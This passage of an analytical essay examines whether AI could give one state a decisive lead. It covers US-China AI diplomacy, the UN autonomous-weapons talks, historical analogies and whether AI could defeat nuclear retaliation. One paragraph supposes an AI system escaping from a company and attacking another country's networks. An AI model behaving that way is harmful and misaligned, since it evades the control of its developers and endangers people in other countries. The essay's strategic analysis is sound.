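The United States and China have gone furthest toward limiting AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, considers this principle necessary but insufficient. He notes that the nuclear states have not agreed on a definition of human control and have no way to hold one another to it. A president might make the final decision after AI systems had selected the evidence and written the list of options. Kimball proposes a binding commitment, technical barriers that prevent automated escalation, and regular reports with independent audits.

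This would make an accidental nuclear war less likely, but it wouldn't limit anyone's lead in AI. Nuclear arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

Diplomats at the United Nations have spent more than ten years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven members, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous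 Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, emphasizes Russian objections that an all-night session failed to overcome.

The conference settled on a weaker mandate on November 21. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that government experts now have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. The consensus rule lets the states with the most advanced weapons block limits on those weapons. Even a strong treaty would mainly govern how armies use AI in combat, so a state could keep a person in charge of every strike and still build a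 decisive lead.

In September 2026 the United States and China also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

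Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he adds that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain "under human control". Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the two countries were competing over the hardware that a treaty would have to count.

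A warning channel is still useful. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick and honest message might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Comparing test methods could also help the two governments reach a shared view of the danger, which a trust dilemma depends on. But neither measure requires either side to give up any capability or allow inspections.

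Pressure for real limits grew during 2026. In July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations, as Kimball describes. In September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Companies rarely ask for restraint on their own main product, although the leading ones might also benefit from rules that slowed everyone behind them.

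Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported that at the November summit in Shenzhen he conceded that AI had some bad elements that needed careful handling, but rejected any global regulation and anything else that might restrain the technology. Katzke and Futerman have always regarded political will as a bigger obstacle than verification. A Chinese official estimating the chance that the United States would hold back could now start from Trump's own words, and would probably put it well below 50 percent.

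## The case that AI will give no state a decisive lead

Racing, sabotage and a treaty are all responses to the possibility that one state could gain a decisive lead in AI. Skeptics doubt that any state can, because they expect AI's effects to arrive too slowly or spread too widely for one state to suddenly gain the power to dictate to the others.

### What electricity did to armed forces

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) makes the most developed historical argument. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and brings most of its benefits when other technologies and organizations adapt to it. Steam engines, electricity and computers fit this definition, but nuclear weapons and submarines have too few uses to qualify.

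Ding and Dafoe expect such a technology to strengthen armed forces through many modest applications rather than one great weapon, and to make the civilian economy better at producing weapons. They also expect this to take decades. Factories could buy dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s, after owners had replaced their central steam engines with a separate motor for each machine and rearranged their plants.

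Armed forces were about as slow. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers at sea saw it as a threat to their authority. Germany's air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938, fifty years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves. Meanwhile, popular writers expected electric death rays. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and championed electricity at sea, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

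A clever use of a new technology isn't enough to give a state a decisive lead, as Russia's experience with radio shows. In 1904 its forces jammed Japanese radio, an early use of electronic warfare. Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, the Germans could listen in on detailed Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked both equipment and people who could encrypt messages. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners in the battle.

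British military communications were far better than Russia's, and Ding and Dafoe attribute this largely to industry. Britain had a strong electrical sector, while Russia depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. To check that Russia didn't simply lag in everything, they also compared submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills, and found the Russian navy much closer to the British.

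If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. The main beneficiary would be a country with many competent AI engineers, not necessarily the one with the best laboratory. The date deserves little weight because it comes from a single case, and Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that newer technologies produce benefits sooner. But the reasons for electricity's delay could still apply to AI, even if the delay is a different length.

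*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, raised the possibility that commercial AI would spread to armed forces so quickly that pioneers would gain little from being first. Ding and Dafoe reply that countries with weak industries may never catch up. Skeptics therefore have two nearly opposite reasons to doubt that any state will gain a decisive lead. AI may spread too easily for anyone to stay ahead, or too slowly for anyone to get far ahead quickly. Either would rule out sudden dominance. But if Ding and Dafoe are right, one country could still pull steadily ahead for thirty years, though its rivals would have time to arm, find allies and copy what they could.

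### From invention to use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to the whole economy. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They separate four stages: invention of new AI methods, innovation (turning the methods into products), adoption by people or firms, and diffusion through society. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden improvement in methods need not bring a sudden change in anyone's power.

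One limit on AI is the harm its mistakes can do while it learns. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars also used trial and error, but it took them more than two decades because cars can kill people. Trial and error is even harder in war. An army can simulate a war with China as often as it likes, but it can't fight China repeatedly to check whether the simulation was right.

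Tests can also mislead. One widely sold hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate during development, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer. People may also have a tool without relying on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the difference between access and reliance still matters.

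Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is again the electrification of factories, and they rely on some of the same research as Ding and Dafoe. The two works therefore support each other less than they might seem to.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight obstacles to the Pentagon's adoption of AI: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, recalls that the Army took from 2013 to 2025 to settle on a new fitness test. He thinks a total war with a country like China would lower most of the barriers, but it wouldn't instantly produce the factories and training needed to use drones in huge numbers, or substitutes for Chinese drone parts, and by then it might be too late to start developing them.

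Fearon also argues, in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a better weapon design doesn't remove conflicts among the people who have to build and use it. If AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, somebody would still have to build the factories, and an army would still have to turn the drones into a working force. Each step involves thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, many of whom know things they would rather not share.

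Militaries may nevertheless adopt AI faster than hospitals. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that military competition rewards early use, that taxpayers and civilians bear much of the burden of failure, and that secrecy keeps outsiders from objecting. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies, a way of buying software that would be too expensive for most businesses. Sullivan also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for military AI, which they say needs deeper analysis.

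This is a good reason to expect that armies won't wait decades to use AI, but a weaker reason to expect them to use it well. Even an army that adopts AI quickly could be slow to learn from it, because a bad system may stay in service for years if the people who make mistakes don't face the consequences and outsiders can't see the mistakes.

### Several races and no finish line

A single lead is also hard to define if states are competing at several things, because a country could build the best model and still come second in most of the others. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) takes up a list of five races from earlier work by Colin Kahl, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. In four of them, states compete to develop AGI, to spread AI through their economies, to dominate the global market for AI technology, and to use AI in their armed forces and intelligence services.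 The fifth is an effort to avoid a race in which competitors neglect safety until there is a disaster.

Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. He estimated that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the American defense budget. He argued that the contest depends more on which military can absorb the technology than on which spends the most.

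Brian Jackson, a RAND researcher, notes that some experts doubt anyone could recognize the moment AGI arrived. Even if there is such a moment, he thinks the winner's benefits would come over many years and be reduced by accidents, misuse and disruption. Borrowing an image from Ding, he describes a sprint to advanced AI followed by a marathon to put it to use.

Some invented numbers show how the runner-up could win the marathon. Country A gets advanced AI two years before country B. Each then gains 10 units a year from it, but A loses 4 of them to AI accidents and disruption, while B, which is more careful, loses only 2. After *t* years A has gained 6*t* and B has gained 8(*t* − 2). B moves ahead when

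8(*t* − 2) > 6*t*

which happens after eight years.

But this argument assumes that A lets B keep competing. Someone who believes in decisive advantage would say that A could use its head start to sabotage or coerce B long before the eighth year. Jackson's argument can't rule this out by itself, because the marathon only happens if the sprint wasn't decisive. The five races also aren't fully separate, since a state that won the first by a wide margin could use its AI in the others.

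### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. In September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The conference broke up without agreement.

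Over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. It rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and built its own bomb.

Washington may have gained something from its atomic monopoly. Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946, and President Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. Historians have found no trace of one, and Iran had also promised the Soviets an oil concession. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. Those planes couldn't carry atomic bombs, but Stalin didn't shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. Perhaps the bomb restrained him, but the Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people in one war and had other reasons to avoid another.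 At most, the monopoly helped the United States protect what the West already held, but it didn't make Moscow give up Eastern Europe.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs: about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But the committee concluded that the attack wouldn't by itself bring surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe.

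The American nuclear monopoly differs from a lead in AI in several ways, most of which weaken the skeptics' case. Bombs took years to accumulate, while the owner of a finished AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow. A threat to destroy Moscow over an election in Poland was hard to believe, but AI might allow milder threats that a government could plausibly carry out, such as shutting down a port for a week. AI might also help its owner sabotage a rival's AI project, whereas the bomb gave Washington no way to stop the Soviet bomb project short of war. And Truman never seriously tried to use the monopoly to subjugate the Soviet Union, so the episode is weak evidence of what a more ruthless leader could have achieved.

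Russia and China now have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in those years, so the comparison understates the skeptics' case in one respect. Fearon points out that the United States hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear program, despite having thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy.

The US nuclear monopoly is good evidence that having a revolutionary weapon first doesn't automatically make other states obey, but it is much weaker evidence that the same holds for a lead that grows quickly and has many uses.

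### If AI speeds up its own adoption

People who expect a fast transition reply that humans had to do all the work of adopting earlier technologies, such as redesigning factories around the electric motor. An advanced AI might itself redesign the factory, write the software, plan the supply chain and train the workers.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the scenario, superintelligence emerges from a research lab in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to require repeated exchanges between research and real-world use. If the scenario is right, much of the slow work would begin only after a superintelligence existed to do it.

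In the RAND volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. That would include much of military planning and procurement. But he takes no position on robotics, and adds that people won't necessarily use AI for everything it can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. That is true only if AI can't also do most of the work in the later stages. Suppose an army would normally take 20 years to adopt a technology fully, and *w* of those years go on things AI can't hurry, such as pouring concrete, testing weapons and winning over reluctant generals. If AI does everything else *s* times faster, and the tasks follow one another, the total is

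*w* + (20 − *w*) / *s*

If adoption would normally take 20 years and AI can't shorten 5 of them (*w* = 5), a tenfold speedup of the rest cuts the total to 6.5 years, and no speedup could cut it below 5. With *w* at 1 year, the same tenfold speedup cuts the total to 2.9 years.

The two sides disagree mainly about *w*. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would make it small, but ordinary factories would have to build the first robots. Simulations could replace some weapons tests, but somebody would have to check the simulations against reality. A *w* of several years seems more likely than one of several months, at least for the first army to try, though that would still be much less time than electricity took.

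A better reply from those who expect a decisive lead is that some attacks need little diffusion. A small team with a powerful model might break into another country's networks without changing how its own army works. Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare because it doesn't have to wait for physical logistics. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow diffusion here either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that slow diffusion supports their forecast about jobs, while their answer to misuse is resilience, with defenses spread across society. The diffusion argument is therefore strong against dominance through a transformed army but weak against dominance through a single devastating attack.

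### What would count against the skeptics

A forecast about the 2050s is hard to refute in time to matter, so skeptics need earlier tests. High benchmark scores wouldn't count against them, because they already accept that AI methods can improve quickly. The number of soldiers with access to a chatbot wouldn't count against them either. Even heavy use of AI in AI research would mainly speed up invention, unless armies and factories also began to change faster.

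The skeptics' case would be much weaker if large military units changed how they fought within months of a new model's release and did measurably better as a result. The Pentagon's 30-day target isn't evidence of this, because it covers only how soon the model arrives. An AI-designed weapon that went from first sketch to mass production in a few months would also weaken their case, because *w* would then be small.

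Other evidence would count against particular arguments. If a country with weak industry but an outstanding AI model overtook a stronger industrial power, Ding and Dafoe would be wrong about what matters most. If the leader in AGI soon also led in the economy, the global market and military use, it would make little sense to treat these as separate races. And if rivals fell from months behind to years behind despite spying and copying, Horowitz's hope that AI would spread quickly would look misplaced.

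The clearest refutation of this view would be a nuclear-armed state giving up a vital interest because a rival had better AI. Governments can't wait for that to happen, because by then the rival would already have a decisive lead.

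## Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

A decisive lead over a nuclear-armed rival depends heavily on whether AI could take away the rival's ability to retaliate. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that a country well ahead in AI could remove that ability, possibly in the mid-2030s. His longer and more technical post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work, but not superintelligence. Such AI would make military hardware much cheaper to design, and he thinks high costs have protected nuclear forces more than the laws of physics have.

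Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that rivals would respond to each advance and that deterrence would probably hold. They said a very sudden leap in AI could change their assessment.

An attacker would have to find and sink the victim's submarines, find its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop it from launching on warning, and intercept whatever survived, all at almost the same moment. Pimpale thinks the best chance would come from a surprise attack in peacetime, when most bombers are at their airfields, mobile launchers are in their garrisons and many submarines are in port. The attacker would then know where nearly everything was except the submarines at sea.

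### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Winter-Levy explains that the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Sound travels further, but the ocean is noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War. They were louder than American ones, and for years they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had placed listening devices. In the mid-1980s, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet said he had known exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. Pimpale believes the United States has since lost this ability against both Russia and China.

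AI could help find submarines by combining many faint signals that mean little separately. These might come from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up a submarine's slight surface wake. Satellites could also shine lasers into the water (lidar), and underwater drones could follow a submarine once it was found. Much of this work is software, which AI already does well.

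Each method of detecting submarines has a physical limit that better software can't remove. A magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 12 kilometers away receives an eighth of what it would receive at 6. Lidar reaches about 200 meters down and cannot see through cloud or ice. A submarine's wake is harder to detect when the submarine moves slowly and stays deep. Small underwater drones have limited power, and they can't easily report what they find without being detected. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that watching the submarines would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

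The victim can also protect its submarines by sending them deeper, playing recordings of them through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping them near its own coast, where its navy can chase off anything following them. According to an article by the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI would help submarines hide too, for instance by letting cheap underwater drones imitate them convincingly.

Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites, worked through many of these moves and countermoves and concluded that missile submarines would probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about technology in general, but thinks AI could give one side years of progress that the other side lacks. He estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could build the necessary surveillance system in two to four years, whereas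 new submarines would take at least five to seven. That gap matters less if the victim can rely on decoys and different patrol routes, which a navy could introduce much sooner than new submarines.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which an attacker would have to find. The United States has no such launchers, but to attack it, China would have to search much more of the ocean for submarines.

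Truck-mounted missile launchers are much easier to find than submarines. Radar satellites can see through clouds and at night, and Pimpale expects the United States to start launching a group of them in 2028 that could eventually watch large areas continuously. AI could sort through the images. Winter-Levy says American intelligence agencies already collect more data than their analysts can examine, and that China's military parades provide plenty of pictures for training AI to recognize the launchers.

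Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, the launcher may move before a weapon arrives. If it drives at 40 kilometers an hour and the missile takes 10 minutes, it can get almost 7 kilometers away. The attacker must either keep tracking the launcher and correct the missile's aim in flight, or bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, and it must do this for every launcher at once. Horowitz doubts that a cautious government would trust so many new systems to work together the first time.

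Hiding the trucks again would be fairly simple. Radar satellites usually look sideways, so mountains block part of their view. Elsewhere, the defender can cover roads with metal mesh to stop the radar and cloth to stop ordinary cameras. It can also send out decoy trucks and, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. Pimpale thinks the mesh, cloth and decoys could be ready within months.

The attacker could respond with satellites that detect exhaust coming through the mesh. The defender might then have to seal its tunnels or run the trucks on electricity. Pimpale notes that this would turn a cheap force that can drive anywhere into an expensive one confined to a few tunnels. Despite the added expense, any missiles that survived would deter an attack just as well.

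### Destroying silos before they are empty

Missiles in silos are hard to destroy, even though every nuclear power knows where its rivals' silos are. A silo can withstand almost anything except a very close hit, and its missile may be launched before the attacker's warhead lands.

Missiles are becoming more accurate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that greater accuracy and better sensors were making nuclear forces more vulnerable. According to Pimpale, they noted that some short- and medium-range missiles already had a circular error probable of 50 meters, meaning that half of them land within 50 meters of the target. A missile that accurate could destroy a hardened silo with a warhead of only 5 kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. With an error of 10 to 15 meters, 0.3 kilotons would be enough. Cold War planners relied on warheads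 of hundreds of kilotons because their missiles often missed by much more.

The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving a weapon's miss distance cuts the power it needs to roughly an eighth.

Small warheads would also kill fewer people. In a 1986 study that Pimpale cites, researchers estimated that 500-kiloton explosions at American missile silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately, and that fallout would kill 2 to 15 million. Pimpale thinks very small warheads could reduce the total to tens of thousands, which might make an attack politically thinkable. His estimate is plausible for silos in empty countryside, but less so for the whole strike, because many bomber bases are close to cities. When Lieber and Press wrote, no intercontinental missile was accurate enough to use such small warheads, but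 Pimpale expects AI to improve guidance because so much of it is software.

The attacker's missiles would also have to arrive before the defender could launch on warning. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could reach most silos in about 10 minutes. Pimpale doubts that leaders could understand the warning, decide what to do and get the order out in that time. Hacking the warning system or killing the leaders might delay a launch further.

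A first strike would be hard to keep secret. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Lieber and Press calculated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy Russia's nuclear forces at their bases. Enough submarines would have to gather near Russia without raising suspicion, while preparations continued elsewhere for months. AI could help plan the strike, but a leaked order or a few unusual satellite pictures could still put Russia on alert.

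The defender can also make it easier to retaliate when it has little time or has lost its leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has the Soviet-era Perimeter system, which can pass on the authority to launch if an attack cuts off the leadership.

### Intercepting what survives

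Missile defense could make up for mistakes in every other part of an attack. If an attacker could reliably stop 50 warheads, it could miss a few launchers and still defeat the retaliation.

Current defenses fall far short of what would be needed to stop nuclear retaliation. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors built to protect the whole country, each with about a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead. If four interceptors aim at the same warhead and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.45^4, or about 96 percent. At four per warhead, the entire stock would be used up on 11 warheads. A single submarine can carry dozens, and Winter-Levy puts the maximum at about 200.

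AI might make interceptors cheaper and better at telling warheads from decoys. Pimpale also wants to put interceptors in orbit, as the American Golden Dome project plans to do, to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release their warheads. But each orbiting interceptor spends most of its time over the wrong part of the world. He estimates that it could take about 10,000 to ensure that one is close enough to stop a single missile. Stopping ten missiles from the same place could therefore take 100,000, and a submarine can fire about one missile a minute.

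Pimpale thinks 100,000 interceptors would cost around $20 billion. Half of this would pay for the interceptors, at $100,000 each, and half for launching them, at $100 per kilogram. At the current price he gives for a Falcon 9 rocket, about $1,600 per kilogram, launching them would cost $160 billion. His estimate also leaves out the cost of replacing interceptors as they wear out or fall from orbit. Winter-Levy mentions discussions in the United States of a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The two figures cover different things, but Pimpale's looks very optimistic.

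A rival would also have time to prepare, because nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit. It could add decoys to its missiles and stage misleading tests so that the attacker would train its AI on bad data. Or it could avoid the defenses. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and a desperate government might smuggle a bomb into an enemy port.

### When missiles cost more than interceptors

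Pimpale's main argument in his AI Frontiers article is that AI could make it cheaper to intercept missiles than to build them. He compares the two using the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In his hypothetical example, a missile costs $1 million. If an interceptor costs $10 million, the defense must spend $10 for each dollar spent on missiles, so it can never keep up. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defense spends only 10 cents per dollar, and the country with better AI can cancel its rival's new missiles for much less than the rival spends building them.

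The defense's cost advantage shrinks if each missile requires several interceptors. If an interceptor costs $100,000 and a missile costs $1 million, the defense loses its advantage once it needs more than 10 interceptors per missile. Stopping a missile with four warheads would cost $1.2 million if each warhead required three interceptors. Convincing decoys would raise the cost further.

Interceptors in orbit are much less cost-effective. By Pimpale's own estimates, each additional $1 million missile fired from the same place requires another 10,000 interceptors, which cost about $2 billion, or 2,000 times as much as the missile. A rival could take advantage of this by keeping its missiles close together, although this would also make them easier to find. Orbiting interceptors are therefore worth their cost only against a few scattered missiles that survive a very successful first strike.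 Pimpale accepts that stopping an undamaged arsenal would probably remain infeasible.

His assumption that costs would fall tenfold is also doubtful. He looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on production and launches. Even if AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three, so a tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production.

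Pimpale reasonably answers that the price of parts includes a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. Its maker must spread the cost of design and testing over few sales. Both AI and mass production could reduce that cost.

Pimpale estimates that an American interceptor now costs $70 million and its silo $21 million. He thinks AI could cut the cost of the interceptor to about $3 million but would do little for the silo, because concrete is harder to make cheaper. The total would fall from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than a fourfold reduction. The reduction could be larger if several interceptors shared a launch site.

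Pimpale is probably right that cheap engineering would change the balance between attack and defense, and a country that was far behind in AI would have reason to worry. But a complete reversal would require large savings in production as well as design, and a rival that doesn't find cheap ways to make the defender waste interceptors. Pimpale says nobody knows how well AI would handle mass production, which depends on practical knowledge that factory workers rarely write down.

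### The odds of a perfect strike

Even an affordable attack would have to be almost perfect. The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea, according to Pimpale. If an attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of eight submarines, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.95^8, or about 66 percent.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all eight | Chance that at least one survives |
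|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 57% |
| 95% | 66% | 34% |
| 99% | 92% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

In reality the chances would probably not be independent, because the attacker would use the same satellites and software to find every submarine. Suppose this system works perfectly 95 percent of the time and fails completely the other 5 percent. Each submarine still has a 5 percent chance of surviving, as in the second row, but the attacker now destroys all eight 95 percent of the time instead of 66 percent. When the system fails, all eight survive, whereas with independent chances a failed strike would usually leave only one.

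Good missile defense would help, but perhaps less than expected. If one submarine survives and fires 100 warheads, a defense that stops each with 99 percent probability has only a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. Even if the attacker also has a 99 percent chance of sinking each of the eight submarines, and all these events are independent, there is still about a 5 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through. This calculation leaves out silos, bombers and every other nuclear power. To dominate all its rivals, the United States would have to be able to disarm both Russia and China. China would have to be able to disarm Russia and the United States, and perhaps Britain and France.

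A leader who expected to be attacked anyway might accept a 1 in 20 chance of losing one or more cities. A leader who merely saw an opportunity to strike would have to trust that estimate, and Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's weapons. The military could test parts of the plan, but it could never rehearse an attack on every real submarine at once, and the target country might have changed something since the last test.

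Pimpale raises the possibility, which this arithmetic leaves out, that a country still able to retaliate might surrender instead. Suppose an attack destroys all of a country's nuclear forces except one submarine but leaves its cities standing. Firing the submarine's missiles would avenge the dead, but the enemy could then destroy the cities. Surrender might be the rational choice, and an attacker that expected it might accept worse odds.

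A state that relied on AI to defeat nuclear retaliation would be risking the whole country. Winter-Levy argues that confrontations between nuclear powers depend less on who has more weapons than on who cares more about the outcome and will run greater risks. A government that has just suffered a nuclear attack would care a great deal about the outcome. A state with such AI would be more likely to threaten an attack than to launch one, and even then its rival could reasonably doubt that it would take the risk.

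### How fear can make nuclear forces more dangerous

Fear of a disarming strike could do harm even if nobody can ever carry one out. Horowitz expects states to be careful about using AI in nuclear systems if they trust their ability to retaliate. States that doubt it have more reason to accept dangerous measures, such as launching on warning, authorizing lower-ranking officers in advance to decide when to fire, or automating part of the response.

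A project can frighten a rival long before it works. China strongly objected when the United States placed THAAD, a missile defense system, in South Korea to stop North Korean missiles. China feared that the system could also help the United States tell Chinese warheads from decoys. A large network of radar satellites would raise similar suspicions, even if its owner wanted it for tracking tanks.

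Some nuclear states already seem to be moving toward faster responses. A Chinese military text allows a retaliatory launch before incoming warheads explode, and Pimpale reports that China allegedly moved in this direction partly because it feared an American first strike. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows a response once there is reliable information that a massive attack is crossing the border. According to the Modern War Institute, North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Horowitz thinks vulnerable nuclear states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting than the United States does.

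These postures are dangerous because warning systems make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. If he had trusted it, the Soviet Union might have launched a real attack.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a state's nuclear posture can affect its risk of starting a war by accident. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs on average once every 20 years. If a patient state has a 1 percent chance of launching in response to each alarm, its risk of starting an accidental nuclear war over 30 years is about 1.5 percent. If shorter decision times raise the chance of launching to 10 percent per alarm, the 30-year risk rises to about 14 percent, even if the attack the state fears is impossible.

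AI could reduce the problem of false alarms or make it worse. There have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones. Its operators might also trust it too much. Horowitz cites experiments in which people who monitored a system with the help of a very reliable but imperfect automated assistant did worse than people without one. Those with the assistant missed problems it failed to report, and followed its bad advice even when their other instruments were correct.

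He expects this overconfidence to be most dangerous when a technology is new and people think it works better than it does. Later, after some accidents, people may trust it too little. A well-tested AI warning system could give leaders more time to think by detecting an attack sooner or recognizing a false alarm. But a government that believes its submarines are becoming visible may not wait for the technology to mature.

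Horowitz also gives reasons to expect armed forces to resist the worst options. Generals want systems that work, and leaders don't like to give up control over nuclear weapons. The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute adds that uncertainty might discourage a first strike, since an attacker that can't trust its own sensors has more reason to wait.

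These reasons apply best to a state that still trusts its ability to retaliate. Horowitz suggests that the nuclear powers might agree to keep people involved in early warning, because none of them wants an accidental war. The United States could accept this fairly easily while its submarines remain hard to find. It would be harder for a country that expected to lose its missiles within ten minutes of an attack, because keeping people involved would slow its response when it thought speed was its only protection.

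## Whether AI could win by cyberattack

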